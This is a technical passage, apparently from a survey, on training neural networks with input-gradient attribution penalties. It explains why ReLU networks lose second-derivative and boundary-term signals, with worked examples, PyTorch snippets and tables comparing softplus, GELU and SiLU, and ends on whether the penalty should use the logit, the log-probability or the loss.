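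The input x affects this product only through the gates, and a small enough change in x flips none of them, so the second derivative with respect to the inputs is zero. The weights appear in the product directly, so g is linear in each $W_j$ as long as the gates and the other layers stay fixed, and its derivative with respect to $W_j$ consists of the remaining factors.

Fel and colleagues write out the resulting update for a penalty on one direction v. Let φ = v·g be the attribution and ½φ² the penalty. Of the two terms in the weight gradient given earlier, only the first remains:

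$$\frac{\partial}{\partial W_j}\,\tfrac12\varphi^2 = \varphi\, d_j\, u_{j-1}^{\top},\qquad u_0 = v,\quad u_j = D_j W_j u_{j-1}.$$

The weight gradient in an ordinary training step is also a backward signal times a forward one, but with the activations $h_{j-1}$ in place of $u_{j-1}$. In the penalty's gradient, the forward signal $u_{j-1}$ is the direction $v$ propagated through the network with the gates frozen and the biases left out. If $v$ is nonzero only on masked features and the first layer is fully connected, then in that layer the penalty changes only the weights attached to those features. In higher layers, it changes only weights on active paths from a masked feature to the logit.

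In every layer, multiplying each entry of $W_j$ by the matching entry of the penalty's gradient and summing gives φ², because φ is linear in $W_j$. A small step against the gradient therefore reduces the sum of squares of $W_j$ whenever φ isn't zero. The penalty acts like weight decay that applies only to the paths carrying the unwanted attribution.

The biases don't appear in the product, so their gradients are zero. Etmann derives this for any penalty on the input gradient of a linear output, such as a logit, when the activations are piecewise linear. The same reasoning applies if the penalty uses the gradient with respect to the activations at layer m. The product then starts at $W_{m+1}$, so the parameters of layers 1 to m can affect the attribution only by flipping gates further up, and they get no gradient from the penalty either. They do get one if the attribution is gradient times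 input, because it also includes the activations at layer m, which depend on those parameters.

These zeros require every layer to be piecewise linear, as leaky ReLU and max pooling are. Softmax attention and layer normalization are not, so a transformer's biases and lower layers receive some second-order signal even if its other units are ReLUs. A nonlinear output, such as a probability, also produces some second-order signal. In their bird experiments, Fel and colleagues put a readout with GELU units on top of the trainable encoder, so the encoder received some signal even from a plain gradient penalty.

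A layer that receives no gradient from the penalty is still trained on the task loss, which can undo the penalty's effect. When Fel and colleagues held the penalized background direction fixed, the encoder came to represent the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. They therefore recomputed the direction during training. With gradient times input and a new direction every 50 steps, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to about 95%.

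### One unit by hand

Take a single unit with two inputs,

$$f = a\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b),$$

with a = 2, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5, b = −1 and x = (1, 1). The sum inside the ReLU is 0.5, so the unit is on and f = 1. Suppose x₂ is the forbidden feature. Its input gradient is aw₂ = 1, and the penalty ½(∂f/∂x₂)² is 0.5.

While the unit stays on, the penalty equals ½a²w₂². Its derivative is a²w₂ = 2 for w₂ and aw₂² = 0.5 for a. For w₁ and b it is 0. The last two columns of this table show the penalty after lowering one parameter and leaving the others alone:

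| Parameter | Gradient of the penalty | Penalty after lowering it by 0.4 | Penalty after lowering it by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₂ = 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| a = 2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.245 |
| w₁ = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b = −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Lowering b or w₁ has no effect on the penalty until the unit switches off, when the penalty drops abruptly from 0.5 to 0. The penalty's gradient with respect to b and w₁ is zero while the unit is on, so training on the penalty can shrink w₂ and a but doesn't push b or w₁ toward switching the unit off.

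The missing signal often matters little, because switching the unit off would also remove the contribution of x₁, which the model may need, whereas shrinking w₂ removes only the forbidden feature's. It matters more when the forbidden feature influences the output by determining whether a unit is on. If x₂ were −1 instead of 1, the unit would be off and the penalty would have no effect, which is the saturation problem again. Integrated gradients solve this problem for the attribution's value but introduce a new one for its derivative.

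### Jumps when a gate flips

The output of a ReLU network is continuous because a unit's output is zero when its gate flips, but the network's input gradient is not continuous. In the example, the gradient jumps between 0 and 1 as b passes −1.5, and any penalty on it jumps too. Etmann describes how ReLU gates divide the input space into polytopes, regions with flat sides, within which the logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant. A penalty on a logit's gradient is therefore constant with respect to the input inside each region and can jump at the borders. The penalty still varies with the weights, so gradient descent can act on it.

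Etmann illustrated this with a network with two hidden ReLU layers of 8 and 5 units, fitted to 1,500 points on a sine curve. With the input fixed at about 1.022, Etmann varied one weight and one bias in the second hidden layer. The input gradient was piecewise linear in the weight, with jumps, and piecewise constant in the bias. The derivative of the squared input gradient with respect to the weight was piecewise linear, with a jump between the pieces, and the derivative with respect to the bias was zero throughout.

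Jumps like these could make training unstable, since a tiny parameter change can abruptly alter the penalty and its gradient. Etmann argues that batches largely prevent this. Each example's jumps occur at slightly different parameter values, so averaging over many examples replaces a few big jumps with many small ones. With a random batch of 256 points, the curves became almost smooth, and Etmann attributes the success of such penalties in ReLU networks to this effect.

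The argument is convincing about the jumps, but the biases still get no gradient from the penalty, because if every example's derivative is zero, so is the average. Consider f = relu(x + b), with 256 inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average penalty, which is the average squared input gradient, equals the share of inputs for which the unit is on. As b rises from −0.5 to −0.4, that share rises from 50% to about 60%. Plotted against b, the average penalty is a staircase with steps of 1/256, which looks like a ramp with slope 1. Automatic differentiation returns the slope of the flat parts, which is zero. Adding examples makes the steps smaller, but the returned derivative is still zero.

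### The derivative of an average

With integrated gradients, the same thing happens within a single example, because the attribution is itself an average along a path. Take f = relu(x + b) again, with baseline 0, input 1 and b = −0.5. The input gradient at a point α on the path is 1 if α > −b and 0 otherwise, so for any b between −1 and 0,

$$\mathrm{IG} = \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[\alpha + b > 0]\,d\alpha = 1 + b = 0.5.$$

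This agrees with completeness, since f(1) − f(0) = 0.5. The derivative with respect to b is plainly 1. The usual code samples points on the path, computes the input gradient at each one and differentiates the average:

```python
b = torch.tensor(-0.5, requires_grad=True)
x = torch.linspace(0.0005, 0.9995, 1000).requires_grad_(True)
g, = torch.autograd.grad(torch.relu(x + b).sum(), x, create_graph=True)
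ig = g.mean()      # 0.5, the correct attribution
ig.backward()
print(b.grad)      # 0, but the correct derivative is 1
```

A million points would give the same zero. The attribution grows with b because the unit switches on earlier along the path, and no individual point registers this. Calculus has a formula for such cases. If the path gradient G(α, θ) has one jump, at α = α\*(θ), then

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\int_0^1 G\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial\theta}\,d\alpha + \left[G(\alpha^{*}_{-}) - G(\alpha^{*}_{+})\right]\frac{d\alpha^{*}}{d\theta}.$$

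Automatic differentiation computes the integral on the right, which is the average of the derivatives. The other term, usually called the boundary term, accounts for the movement of the jump. In the example, G rises from 0 to 1 at α\* = −b, so the boundary term is (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1, which is the entire derivative.

Automatic differentiation misses part of the gradient with respect to weights in the same way. Let f = relu(wx + b) with w = 1 and the other numbers unchanged. The attribution is w + b, so its derivative with respect to w is 1, but automatic differentiation returns 0.5, the fraction of the path on which the unit is active.

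The computed gradient can even have the wrong sign. Suppose w is still 1, but b = 1.5, the baseline is −2 and the input is −1. Negative values like these are common because developers usually rescale pixels to average near zero. The unit is off at the baseline and on at the input, so the attribution is f(−1) − f(−2) = 0.5. Its true derivative with respect to w is −1, but the computed derivative is +0.5. A training step that follows the computed gradient to reduce the attribution lowers w, which raises the attribution instead, to 0.6 at w = 0.9 and to a peak of 0.75 at w = 0.75. Below w = 0.75, the unit is on along the whole path, and the attribution falls to zero with w. Training on this penalty alone would therefore increase the penalty at first but eventually succeed. If a task loss held w near 1, training might never get past the peak.

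### The same error in other fields

Statisticians call the procedure in that code a pathwise or reparameterization gradient. One draws a random number from a fixed distribution, writes the quantity of interest as a function of that number and the parameters, and differentiates before averaging. Lee, Yu and Yang (2018), in *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models*, prove that this gives a wrong answer for models with jumps, since the true gradient also contains an integral over the boundaries between smooth regions. They explain that the boundaries matter despite having zero volume, because they move when the parameters change, which makes it invalid to swap the derivative and the integral.

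*Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) gives a simple counterexample, which is to maximize the average of −½θ² plus a bonus of 1 whenever s + θ ≥ 0, where s is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The pathwise gradient omits the bonus and equals −θ, so training stops at θ = 0. The true gradient there is about 0.4, and the true maximum is near θ = 0.37. In attribution training, therefore, parameters that have stopped moving need not be at a minimum of the task loss plus the penalty.

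The error is hard to notice from the samples. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) studies robots whose simulated physics jumps on contact. Its simplest example is a step function, which is what a ReLU gate is. Every sampled derivative is zero, so the variance across samples is also zero, and a developer who judged the estimate by its noise would think it was perfect.

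Lee and colleagues fix the problem by drawing additional samples on the boundaries, which is practical when the boundaries are few and flat. This would be much harder for attributions in a large network. VGG-16 has over 13 million ReLU units per image, and any of them can switch on or off along the path.

### Whether training suffers

The clearest evidence of harm comes from physics. In *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning*, Rowan (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units to solve a simple differential equation. The loss was an energy, averaged over 250 points, that included half the squared input gradient, so training needed the same mixed derivatives as an attribution penalty. The ReLU network learned a jagged, wrong solution, while a tanh network of the same width learned the correct one.

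The ReLU network fit the known solution well when Rowan trained it directly on that solution, so it was able to represent the answer. But when Rowan started from this fit and switched to the energy loss, the updates increased the energy and led back to the wrong solution. A comparison with the exact derivatives showed that PyTorch had left out the contribution from the moving kinks.

Rowan then estimated each parameter's gradient by raising and lowering the parameter by 0.001 and recomputing the whole energy, so the estimate does include the effect of gates that flip. The network reached a lower energy and a smoother, more accurate solution. This method requires two evaluations of the loss per parameter, which is 300 per step for Rowan's 150 parameters and would be about 276 million for VGG-16.

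Rowan's task is harder than most attribution training. Minimizing the energy requires the right slope everywhere, whereas a mask penalty requires a slope of zero on certain features, which shrinking weights can achieve. Penalties that encourage a particular pattern of nonzero attributions, such as similar values for neighboring pixels, are probably closer to Rowan's case.

Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, found a similar problem with a penalty on the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the parameters, not the inputs. Without the penalty, ReLU and GELU networks both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. A moderate penalty improved the GELU networks but made the ReLU networks worse. Dauphin and colleagues attribute this to ReLU's missing second derivative, which carries information about whether switching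 units on or off would help.

To test this, they gave ReLU an artificial second derivative, a bump around zero, and set GELU's second derivative to zero. Both functions kept their normal outputs and first derivatives. The penalty was more effective with the second derivative than without it, so the missing term affected training. How far this applies to input gradients is uncertain, since the two penalties use different blocks of the Hessian.

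*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) reports more reassuring results from penalizing the input gradient of a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. Its appendix notes that with ReLU the penalty may jump as the parameters change, but ReLU and leaky ReLU networks trained without trouble. Networks with ELU, an activation with a continuous slope, couldn't be trained until a very similar but smoother function replaced ELU. The missing boundary term can't explain that failure, because a continuous slope has no jumps.

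In robotics, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, 2026) reproduced the bias in simple test problems, but found that it seemed to matter little in standard control tasks. A method that only kept the variance low, without checking for jumps, performed well there.

With integrated gradients, a developer can measure part of the missing signal instead of guessing. Completeness holds for all parameter values, so differentiating both sides gives

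$$\sum_i \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{IG}_i}{\partial\theta} = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta} - \frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta}.$$

The right-hand side needs only ordinary backpropagation and is exact. Any gap between it and the computed left-hand side, beyond sampling error, is the boundary term summed over all features. In the one-unit example, the two sides are 1 and 0. A small gap doesn't prove that the computed gradient is reliable, because the errors for different features can cancel, but a large gap means it is unreliable.

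One can also estimate the boundary term from samples near the boundary. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) does this for sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activations as a small number of active features. Each feature has a learned threshold, below which its value is set to zero. The loss on one example is piecewise constant in the threshold, but the expected loss isn't, so the method estimates the gradient of the expected loss from examples whose values lie close to the threshold.

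In the integrated-gradients example, one could treat the gate as rising from 0 to 1 over a window of width 0.1 around the kink, and use that slope only when differentiating the gate. About a tenth of the path points fall in the window and contribute a derivative of 10 each, so the average is 1, the correct value. A narrower window makes the estimate noisier because fewer points contribute, while a wider one includes points far from the kink, where the other units' gates and weights may differ in a larger network.

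## Replacing ReLU with softplus or another smooth activation

Softplus is a smooth curve that follows ReLU closely except near the kink. In a softplus network each gate is a ramp instead of a switch, so automatic differentiation registers the effect of moving a unit toward its on or off state. The function and its first two derivatives are

$$s_\beta(u)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta u}\right),\qquad s'_\beta(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta u}},\qquad s''_\beta(u)=\beta\,s'_\beta(u)\left(1-s'_\beta(u)\right).$$

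The slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1 and passes 1/2 at u = 0. The second derivative is a bump of height β/4. Its total area is always 1, because it equals the total rise in slope, and about 90% of that area lies within 3/β of zero. A larger β makes the bump taller and narrower and brings softplus closer to ReLU.

Dombrowski and colleagues proved that in a one-layer network, softplus equals ReLU averaged over random input noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8/β. The softplus gradient is therefore an average of ReLU gradients at nearby inputs, and a penalty on it constrains that average instead of the ReLU gradient at the input itself. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, but they found that softplus and averaging over noise gave similar-looking attribution maps in those networks.

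### Where the substitution came from

The substitution comes from Dombrowski and colleagues' 2019 attack on attribution maps, in which they used a softplus copy of the network to search for altered images. Raising β from 10 to 100 during the search worked slightly better than keeping it fixed. For DenseNet-121, which is much deeper than VGG-16, they raised β from 30 to 300 because at lower values the copy's attribution map didn't resemble the original network's.

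Their main theorem is that if the input to a softplus network moves along a surface of constant output, the gradient, rescaled to length 1, changes by at most βC times the distance traveled. C depends on the weights and on how small the gradient gets. A small β therefore limits how much an attacker can change the map. They proposed explaining ReLU networks through a softplus copy with β around 1, and this recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures.

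Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, reused the substitution for Integrated Hessians, a method that measures how two features interact by applying integrated gradients to integrated-gradients attributions. For a transformer that correctly classified the sentence "this movie was not bad," the method gave a positive interaction between "not" and "bad." Second derivatives vanish in a ReLU network, so Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus in the trained network, without retraining.

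To justify this, they cite Dombrowski and colleagues as proving that the replacement barely changes a network's outputs and attributions. But the 2019 theorem compares two inputs to one softplus network, not a softplus network with a ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues compare the two networks empirically, and their measurements show the attribution maps converging as β grows.

A bound on the outputs is easy to derive, though. Softplus exceeds ReLU by at most (log 2)/β, which happens at u = 0. Neither function has a slope above 1, so only the weights can magnify this error in later layers. Adding up the errors from all layers gives

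$$\left|f_\beta(x)-f(x)\right|\;\le\;\frac{\log 2}{\beta}\sum_{j=1}^{L-1}\sqrt{n_j}\,\prod_{m=j+1}^{L}\lVert W_m\rVert,$$

where $n_j$ is the number of units in layer j and $\lVert W_m\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $W_m$ can lengthen a vector. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/β, but in a deep network the sum can be enormous. Input gradients have no such bound. At the kink the softplus slope is 1/2 and the ReLU slope is 0 or 1, regardless of β.

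### A second way to satisfy the penalty

The earlier one-unit example shows what the second derivative adds. The unit computes $f = a\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b)$ with a = 2, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5 and b = −1. At x = (1, 1) the sum inside is 0.5, and the forbidden feature x₂ has an input gradient of aw₂ = 1. With softplus, the input gradient becomes $a w_2 s'_\beta(0.5)$, and the gradient of half its square with respect to the bias is

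$$(a w_2)^2\, s'_\beta(0.5)\, s''_\beta(0.5).$$

At β = 1 this is 0.622 × 0.235 = 0.146. The same calculation for other activations, including GELU and SiLU, gives:

| Activation | Input gradient for x₂ | Penalty's gradient for w₂ | Penalty's gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 1.000 | 2.00 | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.993 | 2.04 | 0.066 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.622 | 0.92 | 0.146 |
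| GELU | 0.867 | 2.04 | 0.534 |
| SiLU | 0.740 | 1.42 | 0.326 |

The last column is positive for every smooth activation, so a training step now lowers the bias as well as the weight. Lowering the bias turns the unit off at this input, which satisfies the penalty without removing the dependence on x₂. Suppose b falls to −2 and a ReLU network uses the resulting parameters. At (1, 1) the sum is −0.5 and the attribution is zero. At (2, 1) the sum is back to 0.5, and the input gradient returns to its full value of 1. Setting w₂ to zero would have removed the dependence on x₂ at every input.

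Whether training mainly shrinks w₂ or turns the unit off depends on β and on how close the unit is to its kink. At β = 10, the gradient for w₂ is 31 times the gradient for b, so the weight shrinks first. At β = 1, the ratio is about 6. If the sum were 0 instead of 0.5, the gradients at β = 10 would be 1.75 for w₂ and 1.25 for b, and both effects would be significant. If the task requires x₁, the gradient of the task loss counteracts turning the unit off, but only on inputs where the unit's output helps.

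Smoothing also lets the penalty have some effect on units that are already off. If x₂ is −1, the sum is −0.5 and the penalty has no effect with ReLU. With softplus, the input gradient there is 0.378 at β = 1 but only 0.007 at β = 10, so smoothing helps these units only when β is small.

### Where to make the swap

Swapping the activation after training does not constrain the original network. The attributions then describe the softplus copy, which may behave differently from the original. In the one-unit example with β = 1, the copy outputs 1.95, while the original outputs 1.

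A developer can also use softplus only while computing the penalty and keep ReLU for the task loss. The two networks share their parameters, so each training step changes both. In PyTorch, one activation module is enough:

```python
class SmoothableReLU(torch.nn.Module):
    beta = None                       # None means ordinary ReLU
    def forward(self, u):
        if self.beta is None:
            return F.relu(u)
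        return F.softplus(u, beta=self.beta)
```

The training code sets `SmoothableReLU.beta = 10` before the penalty's forward pass and resets it to `None` afterwards. With checkpointing, the code must reset it only after the penalty's backward pass, which recomputes the layers and would otherwise use ReLU.

Even with shared parameters, the penalty needs its own forward pass, and its signals can't merge with the task loss's backward pass because the activation slopes differ. The task takes 2L − 1 products and the penalty takes 4L − 1. With 50 layers the total is 298, compared with 199 when one network is used for both.

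This swap constrains the attributions of the softplus copy, and the constraint may not carry over to the ReLU network. If the first-layer weights on the forbidden feature are zero, its attribution is zero under any activation, but if the hidden units' contributions only cancel in the copy, the attribution may be nonzero in the ReLU network. For example, two hidden units can cancel at β = 10 if the first has a weight of 1 and a pre-activation of 0.1, which gives a softplus slope of 0.731, and the second has a weight of −0.731 and is fully on. The copy's input gradient is then 0, but both ReLU slopes are 1, so the ReLU network's gradient is 1 − 0.731 = 0.269.

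Integrated gradients carry over better, because a path spends little of its length near any one kink. For a network with one hidden layer, let $a_k$ be unit k's output weight, $w_{ki}$ its weight on feature i, and $r_k$ the total change in its sum along the path. The softplus and ReLU slopes differ by $1/(1+e^{\beta|u|})$, and the area under that curve is 2(log 2)/β. Hence

$$\left|\mathrm{IG}^{\beta}_i-\mathrm{IG}_i\right|\;\le\;|x_i-x'_i|\sum_k |a_k w_{ki}|\,\frac{2\log 2}{\beta\,|r_k|}.$$

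For a path of length 1, a unit with $|a_kw_{ki}| = 1$ and $|r_k| = 1$ adds at most 0.14 at β = 10 and 0.014 at β = 100. For an input gradient, the same unit could add as much as 0.5 at either β.

*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses a smooth activation in place of ReLU while training networks to give misleading explanations, then restores ReLU before testing their predictions and explanations. Because training ends before ReLU is restored, the task loss can't correct any changes the switch causes. A developer who uses this procedure with an attribution penalty should therefore measure accuracy and attributions after the switch.

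A narrower change keeps ReLU's value and gate and substitutes a smooth bump only for its second derivative. Dauphin and colleagues used this artificial ReLU to test the role of the missing term. The penalty is still computed from the ReLU network's real attributions, and the approximation affects only the direction of the parameter updates. Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately perturbed images, offers an indirect comparison. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), a ReLU network classified 33% of attacked images correctly, compared with 36.9% when softplus was used only in the backward pass and 38.7% when it was used in both passes. Most of the gain came from changing the backward pass, but these experiments measured resistance to attacks, not attributions.

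The cleanest option is to train a smooth network and deploy it unchanged, so that the penalty applies to the deployed model's attributions. If the network is converted to ReLU after training, the penalty's effect on its attributions might no longer hold. Changing the activation of a pretrained network may also destroy its accuracy. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports that replacing the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU reduced its accuracy to 0% until it was fine-tuned.

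Fixing β doesn't fix how smooth the trained network is, because larger weights can imitate a larger β. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that

$$s_{\beta_1}(u)=\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1}\,s_{\beta_2}\!\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}u\right).$$

Rescaling a network's weights and biases can therefore exactly cancel the effect of changing β. This didn't happen during training in their experiments, where the weights stayed about the same size at every β. Adding an attribution penalty could cause the weights to rescale, so their size is worth monitoring.

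### The noise in a close copy

For integrated gradients, softplus restores the boundary term that automatic differentiation misses in a ReLU network, so random points on the path give an unbiased estimate of the attribution's derivative in the softplus network. In the earlier example of one ReLU unit with baseline −2 and input −1, the weight gradient came out as +0.5 instead of the true −1. With softplus at β = 10, the estimate's expected value is −0.98.

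The price is noise. Take relu(x + b) again, with baseline 0, input 1, b = −0.5 and a true derivative of 1 with respect to b. In the softplus copy, a random point α on the path contributes $s''_\beta(\alpha-0.5)$. Its mean is

$$\int_0^1 s''_\beta(\alpha-0.5)\,d\alpha = s'_\beta(0.5)-s'_\beta(-0.5)=\tanh(\beta/4),$$

which approaches 1 as β grows. For the mean square, substitute $p=s'_\beta(\alpha-0.5)$, so that $dp=s''_\beta\,d\alpha$ and $s''_\beta=\beta p(1-p)$. Once β is large enough for p to run from almost 0 to almost 1,

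$$\int_0^1 s''_\beta(\alpha-0.5)^2\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\beta\int_0^1 p(1-p)\,dp=\frac{\beta}{6}.$$

The variance is therefore about β/6 − 1, and the number of random points needed for a given precision grows in proportion to β.

| β | Mean of one draw (true ReLU value: 1) | Standard deviation of one draw | Draws for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.83 | about 70 |
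| 100 | 1.00 | 4.0 | about 1,570 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 12.9 | about 16,600 |

At β = 100, 90% of the signal comes from about 6% of the path, so most draws are nearly zero and an occasional one is as large as 25. ReLU has a more severe form of this problem, because every draw is exactly zero. At β = 1 the noise is negligible, but the mean is far from the ReLU value because the softplus copy is a different function.

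Averaging over a batch also reduces the noise from random draws. If the examples in a batch of 256 behave alike, one draw per example reduces the standard deviation at β = 100 from 4.0 to 0.25. On a single path, evenly spaced points are more accurate than random ones. In this one-unit example, β/2 evenly spaced points are enough once β is large, so 50 points at β = 100 give an error of at most 0.2%. This favors a fixed grid for integrated gradients. Expected gradients with one random point per example has to rely on averaging over the batch.

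Janizek and colleagues found a similar trade-off for Integrated Hessians. They proved that, for a one-layer network, the number of path points needed for a given accuracy grows no faster than β². In deeper networks, they also needed fewer points at lower β.

Experiments with penalties on the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the parameters support the noise argument. Dauphin and colleagues trained networks with xΦ(βx), a version of GELU that approaches ReLU as β grows, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Accuracy fell as β increased when they used the penalty, but β made no difference without it. At large β, the penalized networks did worse than networks with ordinary ReLU, which suggests that a rare, very large second derivative can be more harmful than none.

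A reasonable starting point is β = 10 for pre-activations of typical size 1, since the ramp then covers about 0.3 on either side of the kink. If the deployed network will use ReLU, one could raise β gradually, as Dombrowski and colleagues did in their attack:

$$\beta(t)=\beta_0\left(\frac{\beta_{\text{end}}}{\beta_0}\right)^{t/T},$$

where t is the current step and T the last one. Early steps get a usable signal and later ones a closer copy. But their search changed a picture on a fixed network, so its success doesn't show that the schedule suits parameter training, where the noise is greatest near the end.

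### GELU and SiLU

Many current networks already use smooth activations and need no substitution. Among the image networks in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, the vision transformers ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU, and EVA-02 and EfficientNet use SiLU. ResNet101 still uses ReLU, and MobileNetV4 mixes ReLU stages with smooth attention blocks. This is a change since 2021, when Lederer's *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* recommended ReLU as a standard choice because it took little compute and evidence for its competitors was limited.

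GELU is uΦ(u), and SiLU is $u/(1+e^{-u})$. Their second derivatives peak at u = 0, at about 0.8 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU. Softplus reaches the same peaks at a β of about 3.2 and 2, respectively, so both functions are well toward the smooth, low-noise end of the softplus range.

GELU differs from a smoothed ReLU. *Playing the network backward* (2026) gives uΦ(u) + φ(u) as the average of ReLU over standard normal noise added to its input u, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. GELU lacks the second term, so it dips below zero for negative inputs. Its slope slightly exceeds 1 for some positive inputs, and its second derivative, φ(u)(2 − u²), is negative when u is more than about 1.41 from zero.

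The choice of smooth activation affects how a gradient penalty changes the biases. In the one-unit example with the sum at 2 instead of 0.5, GELU's slope is 1.085, and the penalty's gradient with respect to the bias is −0.117. A training step on the penalty therefore raises the bias and moves the unit further into its on state, where the slope falls back toward 1. With softplus, the penalty would always lower the bias.

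If the sum starts at 0.5, training only the bias lowers the sum to about −0.75, the bottom of GELU's dip, where the slope and the penalty are both zero. But raising x₂ by 2 would move the sum to 0.25 and change the output by about 0.64. A smooth activation can thus create new points where the input gradient is zero but the model still depends on the feature. Integrated gradients with a suitable baseline would detect this change.

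### Evidence from trained networks

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made the most direct comparison of activations. They fine-tuned ReLU, GELU and SiLU versions of ResNet-50 in the same way, then trained each to resist small adversarial changes by penalizing the sum of the absolute values of the loss's input gradient. The ReLU network couldn't fit this objective. Its ordinary accuracy dropped sharply, and its accuracy under attack barely rose. The GELU network ended with both accuracies very close to those of an adversarially trained network.

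The penalty also worked on a Swin Transformer, a larger network with smooth activations. Accuracy under attack was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and 0% for normal training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84.2% to 77.8%. Each batch took about 2.5 times as long, 1.85 seconds instead of 0.75.

This is strong evidence that activations matter when a penalty has to shrink the whole input gradient. It is weaker evidence for penalties on the gradient at a few masked pixels, because a network can satisfy those by shrinking the weights attached to the pixels. We also can't tell from the comparison how much of ReLU's failure came from the missing second derivatives and how much from jumps in the gradient.

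Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) tested how stable attributions are in networks trained with softplus throughout. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and added slight random noise to the test images. The table shows the correlation between the input-gradient maps before and after adding noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. All networks in the table had the same weight decay.

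| Network | Test accuracy | Correlation of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 86.8% | 0.63 |
| Softplus, β = 10, mild curvature penalty | 88.2% | 0.73 |
| Softplus, β = 10, stronger curvature penalty | 86.5% | 0.88 |

At β = 10, softplus alone had little effect. The larger gains came from a curvature penalty, which shrinks the second derivatives of the output with respect to the input. At nearly the same accuracy as β = 1, the penalty raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.88. Softplus still mattered because these derivatives are zero in a ReLU network, so the penalty could not reduce them. Computing them all would take one backward pass per pixel, so Dombrowski and colleagues estimated their total size from one random direction per image, with an error of about 6%.

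Lower curvature could also help an attribution penalty work away from the training points, because it limits the kind of bending between them that Heo and colleagues observed. But combining the attribution penalty with a curvature penalty requires a third differentiation, and Dombrowski and colleagues didn't test the curvature penalty on shortcuts.

Smooth activations can also slow training. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) reports that ReLU networks typically converged faster than softplus ones, so training had to be stopped at a fixed validation accuracy for a fair comparison.

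No published work seems to compare ReLU, softplus and GELU under a mask penalty or a penalty on expected gradients. Such a comparison would have to train each network on data with a known shortcut and measure its accuracy on data without the shortcut. Attributions alone would not be enough, because a smoother network could have better-looking attributions without relying on the shortcut any less.

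## Which output is differentiated: logit, log-probability or loss

An input gradient is the derivative of a single number, which for a classifier can be a logit, a probability, a log-probability or the loss. The four gradients all combine the same logit gradients, but with weights that depend on the model's confidence. The choice therefore determines which training examples an attribution penalty has any effect on.

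The literature is inconsistent about which output is differentiated. Drucker and Le Cun penalized the gradient of the loss. In 2017, Ross and colleagues penalized the gradient of the log-probabilities summed over all classes, an expression that doesn't contain the label. But Erion and colleagues restate that penalty as the masked gradient of the loss, and Fel and colleagues also credit Ross and colleagues with a loss-gradient penalty.

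Ross and colleagues justify their choice briefly and empirically. They found that log-probabilities worked best in practice, and that summing them over all classes was slightly more stable than using only the predicted class, although the two were comparable. They suspected that discontinuities near the decision boundary caused the difference. This makes sense because the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability changes abruptly when the predicted class changes, whereas the sum treats all classes alike.

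### The two-class factors

With two classes, let m be the difference between their logits, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) the probability of class 1, and y the label, 0 or 1. The derivative of log p with respect to m is 1 − p, and that of log(1 − p) is −p. The loss is minus whichever of the two belongs to the label. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla m,\qquad \nabla \ell = (p-y)\,\nabla m,\qquad \nabla\left[\log p+\log(1-p)\right] = (1-2p)\,\nabla m.$$

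All three gradients point along ∇m, so they differ only in the factor in front. A squared penalty squares this factor:

| Probability of the correct label | Logit difference | Probability | Sum of log-probabilities | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.0081 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.96 | 0.0001 |

An untrained classifier starts near p = 0.5, where the loss-gradient penalty is active and the penalty on the sum of log-probabilities contributes almost nothing. As the model fits the data, the first penalty weakens and the second strengthens. At 99% confidence in the correct label, the loss-gradient penalty is one ten-thousandth as strong as a penalty on the logit difference.

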